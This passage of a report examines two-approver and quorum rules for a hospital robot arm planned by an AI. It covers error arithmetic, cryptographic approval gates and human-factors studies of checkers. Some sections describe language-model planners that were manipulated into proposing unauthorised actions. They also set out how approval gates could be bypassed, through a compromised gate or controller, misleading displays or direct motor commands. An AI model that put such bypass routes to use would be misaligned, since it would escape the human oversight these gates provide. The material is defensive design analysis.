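A second approver also gives each acceptable request another chance to fail. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of acceptable requests, the first refuses 50 in 1,000 and the second refuses 47.5 of the 950 that remain. The pair refuses 97.5, or 9.75%:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975

Whether these false refusals are justified depends on how rare unsafe requests are. If one request in 100 is unsafe, an independent second approver wrongly refuses about 52 acceptable requests for each additional unsafe one it stops. If one in 10,000 is unsafe, it wrongly refuses over 5,000. Most of those refusals would only annoy the staff, but false refusals can also injure patients, for example when a surgeon needs a clamp immediately and doesn't get it.

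When the second approver copies the first, the rule prevents fewer false approvals and adds fewer false refusals, in the same proportion. If the second approver copies on half of all requests, both effects are half as large as they would be with independent checks. The hospital still has to pay two people and wait for both.

A quorum of any two from the second nurse, the operator and the ward manager changes the balance, if two approvals are enough even when the third person refuses. With the same error rates and independent judgements, the results per 1,000 requests of each kind are:

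| Rule | Unsafe requests allowed | Acceptable requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One approver | 100 | 50 |
| Both of two approvers | 10 | 98 |
| Any two of three approvers | 28 | 7 |

On these figures, the two-of-three quorum does better than a single approver on both counts, but it takes away each person's veto. If the nurse refuses because she has seen the drip line, the operator and the manager can still send the arm through it. When a robot handles objects near people, a hospital could use the quorum and still let anyone at the bedside stop the action.

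### Sagan's argument that redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at US nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) gives three reasons: common-cause failure, shirking, and the tendency of people who feel protected to take more risks.

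*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) illustrates common-cause failure with a DC-10 airliner that had three redundant hydraulic lines. An accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all three. The shared camera exposes approvers to the same kind of failure. A third approver looking at the same picture would reduce the 53 missed requests to 50, and adding more approvers would not reduce them further.

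Sagan also argued that an added component can create a new danger. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* recounts two of his examples, an extra aircraft engine that may explode and an extra guard who may be an infiltrator. This part of the argument applies less well to a two-approver rule because a dishonest second approver, unlike an infiltrator among the guards, cannot act alone and needs the first approver's consent to release a tray. The danger returns if the hospital lists many people and accepts any two, because each added name is another account to steal.

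Laboratory studies, including one by Cymek and colleagues, have found social loafing, in which people put in less effort because someone else shares the task. If a lone approver misses 10% of errors, two independent approvers do worse than that person once each misses more than about 32%, because 0.316 × 0.316 = 0.1. Each could therefore miss about three times as many errors before the hospital lost the whole benefit of the second approver. At high dependence, the threshold falls from 32% to about 17%.

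To illustrate shirking, Sagan supposed that a guard working alone is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' failures are independent, two guards at 60% each give a combined 84%, and three give 83%. Five give only 56%, less than one guard alone, and six give no protection. Bunn replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that a proportional loss is more plausible. If each added guard leaves the others with 85% of their previous effectiveness, two guards reach 87% and five reach about 92%.

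Their disagreement matters for large guard forces but hardly at all for a pair, which beats a single guard on either assumption. Two approvers also beat one if they are independent. Suppose an approver misses 10% of errors when working alone, but shirks when paired and misses 25%. Two such approvers together miss 6.3% if they are independent, 8.9% if they are moderately dependent, and 15.6% if they are highly dependent. Moderate dependence therefore leaves little reason to pay for the second person, and with high dependence the two-person rule makes the hospital less safe. Shirking or dependence alone would have left some benefit.

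Bunn also thought that effectiveness per guard might rise with numbers, because guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. Similarly, a nurse might find it easier to refuse an impatient surgeon's request if she knows that a colleague is checking it too. Bunn's main point was that nobody knew how effectiveness really changed with the number of guards, and that mock attacks could help to measure this. But he warned that guards who know they are in a test may shirk less than usual. Approvers might also be more careful than usual if a hospital told them when it was planting faults.

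Overconfidence increases the number of unsafe requests, not the share that approvers miss. Norman compares it to driving faster because of wearing a seat belt. A hospital might let the arm carry trays over patients, instead of around the bed, because two people now approve each movement. If a lone approver misses 10% of unsafe requests and a pair misses 2.3%, the benefit of the second approver disappears once unsafe requests become 4.4 times as common. The table gives the limits, assuming a lone approver misses 10%.

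| Dependence | Pair does worse if each member misses more than | Pair does worse if unsafe requests grow by more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 32% | 10 times |
| Low | 30% | 6.9 times |
| Moderate | 27% | 4.4 times |
| High | 17% | 1.8 times |
| Complete | 10% | Any increase |

Each column assumes that nothing else changes, so a hospital with both shirking and overconfidence would reach its limit sooner. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-cause failure. Like the calculations for the hospital arm, the simulation shows what would happen if people behaved as assumed, but not how often they do.

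Norman also notes that dedicated workers defeat safety measures that get in the way of their work, for example by propping open locked doors. At the bedside, a busy nurse might lend a colleague her badge so that one person can give both approvals. If that happened on one request in five, two otherwise independent approvers would miss 28 unsafe requests in 1,000 instead of 10.

### Giving the approvers different roles and information

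The usual reply to Sagan is to choose a second approver who is likely to make different mistakes, and the model supports this. Suppose half of the unsafe requests have a fault at the bedside, such as a drip line in the way, and half have a fault in the data, such as a wrong identity code. The nurse misses 2% of the bedside faults and 18% of the data faults, and the operator does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss about 4 in 1,000 unsafe requests, compared with 10 if their errors were independent. THERP has no level for this because Swain and Guttmann modelled only cases in which one failure makes another more likely.

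This result holds only if each approver also keeps checking the other's area. If the nurse checks only the bedside and the operator checks only the data, they miss 20 in 1,000. That is still good, but each fault then has only one checker, and stealing the nurse's key would be enough to get a dangerous path approved.

Giving the two approvers different roles does little to prevent a common-cause failure if both depend on the same source of information. The operator and the nurse have different expertise, but neither can see behind the bed rail on the camera. The hospital could have the nurse look directly at the bed before she approves. If she notices 40 of the 50 dangers hidden from the camera, the pair misses 13 dangers instead of 53. A third approver at a screen would have prevented only 3 of the 53 misses.

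The closest measurement agrees with this. In Yang and Park's study, the estimate of a was 26 percentage points lower when the two steps used different areas of the screen, other factors being equal. The result is preliminary and comes from students working alone, so it is weak evidence of how much a hospital would gain. Still, it suggests checking what each approver looks at before paying for another approver.

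## Security design: how a quorum withstands one compromised approver

The calculations so far assume both approvers are honest but sometimes miss a fault. A thief with the operator's key will approve a dangerous request on purpose. The hospital then depends on the nurse, so the gate has to make sure her approval is genuine, it covers this exact action, and the arm cannot move without it.

### What the gate checks

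A digital signature is a value that a device computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message, but can't use the public key to forge a signature.

In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the approval software writes the request in a fixed format and computes its hash, a 256-bit fingerprint that changes if any character of the request changes. Each approver then signs a short record containing the hash. If the nurse approves a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second and the planner later submits 0.52, the hashes differ and her approval no longer counts. This technique, called action binding, prevents anyone from using an approval for a different action.

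Binding covers only what the request contains, so the hospital's requests would need to include the tray's identity code, the planned path and the limits. A request for "the blue tray" would cover every blue tray on the trolley.

In the companion draft, EP-QUORUM, Schrock builds the gate from a series of checks, all of which must pass. If the thief with the operator's key wants the arm to carry an uncovered scalpel over the patient, each check blocks one way of doing so without a second approver.

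The thief could try to forge an approval in the nurse's name. To stop this, the gate checks every signature against the public key on record and rejects the whole set if any signature is invalid, even if enough valid ones remain. The nurse's device must also have checked her PIN or a biometric such as her fingerprint, so picking up her security key from a desk is not enough.

Action binding prevents the thief from attaching the nurse's genuine approval of a harmless tray to the scalpel request, because the hashes differ. A porter with a valid key for some other purpose could not approve the request either, because the gate accepts only people listed for this kind of action, each in a listed role.

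A cruder trick is to submit the operator's approval twice. The gate prevents this by requiring the approvers to be different people. It also bars the initiator, the person or system that proposed the action, from approving it. In the hospital, the software would probably record the AI planner as the initiator, so the nurse who asked for the tray could approve her own request unless the hospital separately excluded her.

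An organisation can turn off this check on names, but not the separate check on keys, which catches one device enrolled under two names.

If these tricks fail, the thief has only one of the two required approvals, and the threshold check won't authorize any movement, even a slower or shorter one. The thief might keep that approval and spend days trying to steal a second key, so the 900-second window limits the time available.

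The gate also refuses an action when it cannot complete a check, for example because a record is missing or unreadable. If it cannot reach the list of cancelled keys, the result is "indeterminate" and the arm stays still. *Governed Action Protocol (GAP)* (Shovan, 2026) applies the same principle to physical machines: for dangerous actions, a timeout must never count as approval. It also has the gate reject negative values for limited quantities such as force, because a check against only the maximum would accept minus five.

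All these checks depend on the gate applying the right rules. A thief could send the operator's approval with a policy that requires only one approver. To prevent this, the gate must get its policy and list of approvers from a source the sender does not control, and each signature also covers a hash of the policy.

*Authorization Receipts* adds protection against reuse. The gate accepts each set of approvals only once, so yesterday's approvals cannot repeat the movement today, when the patient may be sitting up. Each approval also names the system that should receive it, because two robot arms with separate records could otherwise each accept the same approvals once. All approvals for one attempt carry the same random number, which stops a thief from combining the nurse's approval of one attempt with the operator's approval of another.

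### An ordering method that did not work

Some organisations want people to approve in a set order. A hospital might want the ward manager to sign only after a nurse and an operator have checked the tray. Until September 2026, EP-QUORUM enforced the order by putting a hash of the previous approver's record into each new record. The hash did not cover the previous approver's signature.

This was unsound because none of the three records depended on anyone having signed, so software could write them all in advance. The manager could sign first, then the operator, then the nurse, and the software could present the approvals in the proper order. Every signature would be valid and every link correct. The times in the records would not reveal this, because the same software fills them in.

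Schrock's September version links each record to the complete previous approval, including the signature. Nobody can compute that link until the previous person has signed, so the manager has to sign last. The gate rejects chains made the old way. The new links still do not prove when anyone signed or that the manager looked at the earlier decisions.

Formal verification had not prevented the mistake. In August, Schrock reported a computer-checked model proving that ordered chains had no loops or branches. This was true of the old chains, but people can still sign such a chain in reverse. Schrock claims no formal proof for the new method. Three reference programs give the same results on all the published test cases, but they share one code repository and could reflect the same misunderstanding.

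The hospital can avoid the problem by letting the nurse and the operator check in either order, because their checks are independent.

### More approvals as the risk rises

EP-QUORUM sets out how to count approvals, but leaves each organisation to decide which robot actions need them. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, propose a rule for robots whose planner is a language model. Software gives each action a risk score, based on factors such as the type of action, the object, the place and the force. Two thresholds then determine the number of approvals:

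| Risk score | Approvals required | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below the first threshold | 1 | Driving along a public corridor |
| Between the thresholds | 2 | Entering a restricted area |
| At or above the second threshold | t, from a list of n people | Handling hazardous material, disabling a safety interlock |

Like SINT Protocol's tiers, the rule reserves people's time for the actions that matter most. The planner cannot lower the score by describing an action more mildly, because separate software first translates each proposal into a standard form. But Chepuri and Srivastava give no values for the scores or thresholds. A hospital might require one approval for a closed box of bandages and two for instruments that pass over a patient. If the camera fails to recognise an uncovered blade, though, a scalpel could get the same score as the bandages and need only one approval.

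Chepuri and Srivastava also prove a theorem about the highest level. Suppose a high-risk action requires a threshold signature, a single signature that needs the key shares of at least t people. An attacker who controls fewer than t shares then has only a negligible chance of getting an unauthorised action past the approval check. In cryptography, "negligible" means that the chance shrinks so fast as keys get longer that it is too small to help an attacker with realistic computing power.

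To get an action approved, an attacker with too few shares would have to forge a new signature or reuse an old one. The security of the signature scheme rules out forgery. Reuse fails because each signature covers the action, a summary of the robot's situation, an expiry time and a counter. With a threshold of t = 2, a thief who has only the operator's share therefore cannot get an action approved.

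The theorem is about keys, however, and a hospital wants to know whether different people reviewed a request. Schrock warns that combining enough shares of a secret does not show this. The theorem would still hold if a nurse set her device to contribute its share automatically.

This protection also depends on several assumptions. The attacker must not control the gate, its clock, its records or the low-level controller, and must not be able to send the motors commands that bypass the gate. The keys must be independent and stored securely. The robot's software must also report its location correctly. If it reports one room while the robot is in another, the gate can correctly approve an action that the robot then carries out in the wrong place. In the tray example, the software might report bed 4 when the robot is at bed 5.

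Chepuri and Srivastava's evaluation provides very little evidence about human approval, because no people took part as approvers. They ran 16 software tests, some of which covered approval signatures. They then wrote 11 unauthorised actions by hand, including one attempt to bypass the approval threshold. The gate blocked all 11 and allowed all seven legitimate actions. The single blocked attempt on the threshold shows that the approval check runs, but not how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

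In a larger experiment, two language models planned tasks while receiving misleading information. Over 240 trials they proposed 109 actions outside their instructions, and the gate rejected every one. This is good evidence that a gate can block unauthorized actions from a manipulated planner. But the trials tested whether actions matched the signed instructions, not whether enough people had approved them. They also used descriptions of actions rather than a robot or a simulator.

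During development, the gate let a robot return to its base even though its battery wasn't low, because nobody had written the low-battery condition into the signed instructions. Once the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. A hospital could make a similar mistake by leaving uncovered blades off the list of things that need a second approver.

### How many approvers to list

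The quorum affects both security and how often the robot can work. Suppose each approver has a 1% chance of being compromised and is available 90% of the time, independently of the others.

| Quorum | Chance that an attacker controls enough approvers | Share of the time that enough approvers are available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1-of-1 | 1% | 90% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01% | 81% |
| 2-of-3 | about 0.03% | 97.2% |

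For 2-of-3, either exactly two people are compromised or all three are. With p as the chance for each person:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.03%

Putting 0.9 in place of p gives the availability, 0.243 + 0.729 = 97.2%.

With a 2-of-2 quorum, trays that need approval would be unavailable almost a fifth of the time. Listing a third person makes a takeover three times as likely, because a thief can choose among three pairs. A takeover is still over 30 times less likely than with a single approver, and the arm is available more often. A 3-of-5 quorum improves on both measures, with a 0.001% chance of takeover and 99.1% availability, but the hospital would have to train five people and get three of them to answer every request.

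The assumption of independence is as doubtful here as it was for mistakes. If all the approvers' keys depend on one hospital login system, an intruder who takes over that system may get every key at once. If the chance of that is 0.1%, the chance that an intruder gets enough keys to approve an action rises from 0.01% to 0.11% for 2-of-2 and from 0.03% to 0.13% for 2-of-3. Protecting the login system would then matter much more than the choice between the two quorums. Absences also coincide. If an emergency occupies the whole team 5% of the time, and each person is available 90% of the time overall, the 2-of-3 quorum is available 94.2% of the time instead of 97.2%.

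The table also leaves out honest approvers who miss the danger. Suppose a thief with at least one stolen key submits one dangerous request, and each honest approver misses the danger 10% of the time. The chance that the request gets through is then about 0.2% for 2-of-2 and 0.6% for 2-of-3, compared with 1% for a single approver. Against this attack, the 2-of-2 quorum is about five times as safe as one approver, rather than 100 times. The 2-of-3 quorum is less than twice as safe, because the thief needs only one of the two honest approvers to miss the danger.

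A thief can also keep sending requests. If a nurse misses one dangerous request in ten, the chance that she approves at least one of ten such requests is 65%. Schrock makes a signed refusal final, but only for that request. The hospital would also want a refusal to alert somebody, so that the thief cannot keep trying until the nurse approves one.

### When the scene changes after approval

The space around a hospital bed can change within seconds of an approval. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a visitor three metres away reaches the bed in less than two seconds. The safety standard ISO 13855 assumes that a reaching hand moves faster, at 2 metres per second, according to Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

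The approvals therefore need a short expiry. EP-QUORUM's 900-second window limits only the time between signatures, so the arm could still act long after the last one. Schrock leaves that limit to a separate expiry time, which the gate has to check against a trusted clock. For physically dangerous actions, Shovan has the gate record the time itself and ignore any time supplied by the requester, so that nobody can make an old request look new.

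Expiry alone cannot solve the problem because approvers need time to look at the scene. Shovan sets a minimum of 30 seconds for an approval stage for irreversible or critical actions, and a person can walk 48 metres in that time. The gate therefore has to check the scene again just before it releases the action.

*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a factory. An AI planner proposes restarting a conveyor, and while the proposal waits for an operator to confirm it, somebody pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still valid in form when it reaches the controller, but it would now start the conveyor while a person is working on it.

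In the experiments, when a program outside the controller made the last check using a copy of the line's state, there was always a gap in which a pause could go unnoticed. The check missed pauses that came from a few milliseconds to over 100 milliseconds after the command. The gap closed only when the controller checked its own state in the same cycle that started the movement.

A check in the hospital arm's controller could do this for facts the controller itself holds, such as whether somebody has paused the arm. It could not do it for the nurse's position, because that information comes from cameras or scanners and is always slightly out of date when it arrives. D'Agati and colleagues used software controllers and say their method does not provide physical safety.

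The gate also needs a sensible test for whether the scene has changed. The strictest test would refuse if anything had changed since the approvers looked, but something nearly always has. D'Agati and colleagues give a formula for how often such a test wrongly cancels a valid command when changes arrive at random:

1 − e^(−λΔ)

Here λ is the number of changes per second and Δ is the time between the two checks. If the readings change once every ten seconds on average and 20 seconds pass between the checks, the gate would cancel 86% of acceptable requests. In the experiments, a test that counted every change in the cell cancelled up to 100% of valid commands.

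*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that make an action unsafe from those that don't, for AI agents that manage computer systems. A stored file may change because someone added a routine audit note or because it failed a quality check, but only the second makes the file unsafe to use. A better gate tests the facts on which the decision depends. For the tray, these might be that the gripper holds the right tray, nothing blocks the planned path and the nurse is at the agreed spot.

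Checking only the present conditions can still let an outdated approval through. Suppose the nurse pauses the arm to untangle a drip line and then lets it resume. The path is clear again, so an approval from before the pause would pass, even though whatever made her stop may be a good reason to look again. The method of D'Agati and colleagues can catch this because the controller counts changes to its state, including changes that are later reversed. A hospital could use a simpler rule that any pause cancels all waiting approvals.

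Someone can step forward just after even a good final check. From then on, protection depends on safety functions that work throughout the movement. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 put the formulas for the minimum distance between person and robot in a binding annex.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a working version of speed and separation monitoring, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field and stops when the person enters the protective field. If the warning field extended from 0.7 to 1.7 metres, the robot would move at half speed when a person was at 1.2 metres.

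### What a quorum cannot prevent

Two approvers can still collude, although the signed records would help investigators to identify them afterwards, which may deter some people.

One person may also have enrolled under two identities with two keys, so enrolment needs as much protection as approval. Schrock is particularly concerned about the company that runs the approval service. It cannot forge the nurse's signature, but if it controls the list of approvers, it can add its own key under her name. Schrock would have the hospital sign the list, or have a hospital administrator or several existing approvers confirm each new entry.

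Schrock calls misleading displays the gravest risk in the design. Approvers sign a hash they cannot read, so they rely on a screen to show what it represents. A corrupted approval service could show the nurse a closed tray and the operator a routine path while both sign a request to move the scalpel. Thieves have used the same method against cryptocurrency accounts that require several signatures.

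The first defence is to generate the display from the exact request the approver signs, rather than from a separate description. For the most serious actions, Schrock also requires a second display from a different supplier. If the AI planner gives a reason for its request, the screen should label the reason unverified, and both approvers should see the same text. Hospitals can also run drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the screen does not match the request.

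A simpler defence is for the nurse at the bedside to look at the tray, because no approval service can change what she sees there. Even an accurate display of the request would not tell her whether somebody had put a scalpel on the tray after the software identified the tray. This is another reason to have one approver in the room.

Finally, an attacker may take over the gate itself. Schrock distinguishes three arrangements. In the strongest, the system that carries out the action checks the approvals, so only someone who controls that system can get around them. In the second, a separate program sits between the planner and the machine. It protects well against a faulty or manipulated planner, but anyone who can change its code can bypass it. In the weakest, the software records approvals but blocks nothing. The hospital would get the strongest arrangement if the arm's own controller refused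 every movement command without valid approvals, including those sent through a service port.

### Why stopping must never need a quorum

A two-approver rule makes it harder to start a dangerous movement, but it could delay or block a stop if it applied to stopping too. With the availability figures above, a 2-of-2 quorum could not stop the arm 19% of the time, and a thief with one key could keep it moving by withholding approval. Even if both approvers were present, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel 50 centimetres if they took two seconds to agree.

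An unnecessary stop usually causes a delay, but a failure to stop can crush someone's hand. Anyone near the arm, including the patient, should be able to stop it, and so should automatic protections. This lets one malicious or nervous person hold up the work repeatedly, but a hospital can deal with that afterwards by finding out who pressed the button and why.

Ding and colleagues built this arrangement around a humanoid robot that moves small cubes in an area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone passing through, covers the open side. The robot stops without anybody's approval if someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, or if the wireless connection is lost. It may move again only after a person has dealt with the cause and confirmed a manual reset.

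A walking humanoid falls over if its power is cut, so Ding and colleagues stop it by bringing it to a balanced standstill. They could not certify the standstill because it depends on the robot's own balancing software. The hospital arm poses a similar problem when it holds the hot tray above the patient's legs.

Chepuri and Srivastava handle such cases by authorising a small set of emergency actions in advance: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. Stopping and calling for help need few conditions, but releasing force or returning to a safe position can hurt someone, for example if the gripper lets go of the tray too soon. The hospital would have to specify in advance when the arm may do either, and the arm's safety functions would have to stay on throughout.

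A quorum can still help decide what happens after a stop. Under Shovan's proposal, a provisional block on a machine's action takes effect immediately, and only making it permanent requires a quorum. If the quorum never responds, the block on a physically dangerous action renews automatically, every 72 hours by default.

Shovan also lets an operator prepare a single-use credential, such as a printed QR code, that lifts a provisional block when the gate is out of reach. This would let one person restart a blocked robot, so a hospital that wants two people to agree on a restart should keep the code where neither can get it alone.

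## Controlled experiments: do two checkers catch more than one?

Requiring two people to approve a request does not ensure that either of them will notice the scalpel on the tray. Most experiments comparing pairs of checkers with individuals were done in psychology laboratories, where people checked simulated chemical plants, medical images or circuit boards. Pairs usually caught more than individuals, but in some experiments the gain was small or absent.

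### A robot test without people

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* reports the closest experiment on robots. The researchers simulated a robot arm on a mobile base in a space shared with people, and had it request medium- and high-risk actions with and without approval. An approval gate blocked every unapproved request, and all of those requests went ahead when the researchers removed the gate.

The test shows that the gate works, but not how well anyone decides when to open it. Software generated each approval at random, with no people involved, and the researchers left human judgement to a later study. The gate scored 100% even though random approvals would not protect a patient. The test also involved only one approval per request. If two approvers each tossed a coin, they would let through a quarter of all unsafe requests, and the gate would still score 100%.

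The simulation's test of monitoring during movement has a similar weakness. The software detected 61.3% of the violations the researchers introduced, such as excessive force, but they had set its average chance of detecting a violation at 60%.

### Sharing the job of watching a machine

In 2016, Cymek and colleagues tested 36 people, nearly all of them students, in a simulated chemical plant. For about 48 minutes, participants simultaneously ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and monitored an automatic control system. The system displayed a diagnosis such as "temperature high", which participants could verify by opening two raw readings. Some participants worked alone. The others believed that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count.

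On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner each checked 85, a drop known as social loafing. Each pair together checked 125, counting any diagnosis that either partner had checked. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person.

The results support a weaker conclusion. Pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked instead of 32, a reduction of 40%, and a study of 36 people could easily fail to confirm a benefit of that size. Still, much of the benefit of adding a second person was lost to loafing. Two people as diligent as those who worked alone, each choosing independently what to check, would have covered about 137 diagnoses, and the actual pairs achieved only about half of that gain over one person.

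The automation never failed in this experiment, so the results show how often people checked it but not whether they would have caught a fault. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had already measured both in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), with 46 people in a similar plant. Those who shared the monitoring checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect was smaller among people who expected the researchers to track their individual performance and tell them the results afterwards.

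Cymek found a stronger effect of feedback in two further experiments, published as *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the task and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even combined, two such people did no better than one person working alone. But people who expected individual feedback did about as well as those working alone, and pairs of them did better than individuals.

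The feedback was due only after the experiment, so people improved because they expected it rather than because they learned from it. A hospital could do the same by planting faults in test requests and telling approvers beforehand that each of them would get their own results. A score for the pair would be less useful because a careless approver could rely on a careful colleague to raise it.

### Checking one after the other

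The plant operators monitored at the same time, but a nurse and a robot operator will often approve a request one after the other. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) studied sequential checking using images that resembled mammograms. Participants searched 320 images for the letter E, hidden in visual noise along with similar-looking Fs. One image in ten contained an E. The images were blurred until participants moved a sharpening tool over them, which let Cymek measure how much of each image they searched and for how long.

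In the first experiment, with 60 people, nobody saw a partner's answers. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, counting a target as found if either partner marked it. This scoring matches a rule that lets either approver refuse a request. Two independent people who each found 40% would together find about 64%, so there was no sign of loafing. Members of pairs individually found slightly more than people working alone, though this may have been chance.

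The two people in each pair worked on unconnected computers, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. The experiment is therefore a good test of what happens when people know about a second check but have no contact with each other. Its results are a poor guide to how two nurses work when they know each other, share a screen and talk about the tray.

The pairs also spent more time on each image, a combined 15.3 seconds compared with 8.0 seconds for one person, and the display put everybody under mild time pressure. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from extra searching rather than from having a second person. The experiment did not test one person working alone with twice the time. That comparison is important for a hospital, because asking one nurse to look for 20 seconds is much easier than finding two nurses who can each look for ten.

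False alarms nearly doubled, from 1.6 per person to 3.0 per pair over the 320 images. This roughly matches the earlier calculations for adding a second approver who can refuse. The numbers are low, but participants were looking for a clearly defined letter. Approvers judging whether a drip line is too close to the arm's path would probably disagree more often.

Cymek's second experiment, with 57 people, tested what happens when the second inspector can see the first one's marks. The marks actually came from a script and were all correct for the first three quarters of the images. In the last quarter, the script left all nine targets unmarked, as if a reliable colleague had become tired.

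Second inspectors spent less time on each image (7.0 seconds) than first inspectors (8.9 seconds), but not significantly less than people working alone (7.6 seconds). In the last quarter, second inspectors found 34% of the targets and people working alone found 36%, which was not a significant difference either. Seeing a colleague's answers therefore did little measurable harm here, although groups of about 19 people may be too small to detect a moderate effect.

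Second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms, an average of 0.4 compared with 1.6 for people working alone. They may have become reluctant to add a mark where a reliable colleague had left none. The same reluctance in an approver would reduce false refusals, but it could also stop a nurse from refusing when she has a vague but correct suspicion.

An earlier study by Cymek and Manzey (2022) found that seeing a partner's answers had a larger effect. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. When second checkers could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner, they checked much less and found fewer defects. They did not check less when the ratings were hidden. Pairs found more defects than individuals in both cases.

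Cymek suggests that loafing may have been worse in 2022 than in 2024 because of the other tasks, since people under pressure have more reason to leave work to a colleague. If so, the 2022 result is a better guide to what happens at the bedside, where the second nurse also has a patient to watch and a procedure to follow.

The partner's record also affects how carefully people check. Cymek describes a document-checking study in which second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In another study, people looked for flaws in images of a copper component. Those who were told that their partner was highly experienced did not find fewer flaws as a result. The partner had found only 66% of the flaws, and people apparently judged the partner by this performance rather than by the description they were given.

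This is a problem for robot approvals, because unsafe requests should be rare. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, a first approver who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time. A colleague who sees those approvals will see almost no difference from careful work. Hiding the first approver's answer from the second avoids the problem. A hospital that has to show the answer could sometimes plant an unsafe test request already marked as approved, so that second approvers have a reason to keep checking.

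### Looking without noticing

In the experiments so far, people who missed more faults had mostly also checked less. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch found in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) that people can search just as much and still notice less. They asked students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot arm appeared to have inspected and marked first. The researchers had actually prepared the marks, which were correct for the first three quarters of the boards but left out five defects in the last quarter.

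The 42 participants in the analysis searched about 90% of each board, and the groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched or the time they spent. Both groups also reported trying hard. Yet people working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects, while people following the robot found 3.3. The miss rate was 15% for people working alone and 34% for people following the robot.

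The evidence is only suggestive. It depends on five defects per person, and the published test result implies a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. In a two-sided test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would be about 7%, above the usual 5% limit. But the explanation is plausible, and Cymek and colleagues cite similar findings from other settings. In one study, people opened the information that would have revealed an automation error, but missed the error and could not say what the information had been. In another, most pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation.

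A hospital therefore cannot use a log of how long an approver kept a request open, or which parts of the screen they viewed, to prove that they paid attention. Such a log would have looked much the same for both groups of circuit-board inspectors. A minimum viewing time might prevent the fastest rubber-stamping, but it would not stop a nurse from looking at the tray while thinking about something else.

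The participants were checking after a machine, not after another person. Robot approvers do the same, because the gate's software checks each request before either approver sees it. If the screen shows a green "checks passed" label, the nurse and the operator may both look less carefully, making the label a common cause of failure. The hospital could have approvers record their own judgement of the tray before they see the software's result.

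### Crews and automation bias

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the automation gave no warning, as when a nurse overlooks a drip line that the software did not flag. In a commission error, someone follows the automation's instruction even though other information contradicts it, as when a nurse approves a tray marked correct on the screen although the label in front of her shows another patient's name.

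In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person helps. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make omission errors and commission errors. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Mosier and Skitka studied aircrews again in 2001 and, according to Cymek and colleagues, also found no obvious advantage for teams.

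These are the least encouraging results for a two-approver rule, because the approvers are there to resist a mistaken machine. The study from 2000 did not directly measure how often each crew member checked the automation, so we cannot tell whether they left the checking to each other or both looked and believed the machine. Individual feedback might help if approvers leave the checking to each other, but if they trust the machine too much, they need information that does not come from the planner, such as the label on the tray.

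The training result suggests using training for some errors and explicit questions for others. Approvers can learn to compare an instruction with the evidence, which helps when the planner proposes the wrong tray, but it is harder to train them to notice something that no prompt mentions. The hospital could ask explicitly about some of these things, for example by having the nurse confirm that no tube or drip line crosses the path. This should help with foreseeable hazards, but a longer list takes longer to answer and gives approvers more boxes to tick without thinking.

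Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied accountability among airline pilots in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern afterwards, so it does not show that feeling accountable caused the better performance, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and perform better.

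Pilots also tended to "remember" expected signals that had not appeared. A nurse who approved the wrong tray might likewise sincerely report having read the right name on the label, so an interview after an accident is weak evidence of what an approver checked.

### Simulated drug checks

Two nurses checking a drug together are doing a task similar to approving a tray. Douglass and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned nurses to check drugs alone or in pairs in a simulation, and found that the benefit of the second nurse depended on the type of error. One would expect this if some errors are visible to anyone who looks, while others require a calculation or knowledge that both nurses may lack. If so, a second approver would help more with a mislabelled tray than with a force limit that neither approver knows how to judge.

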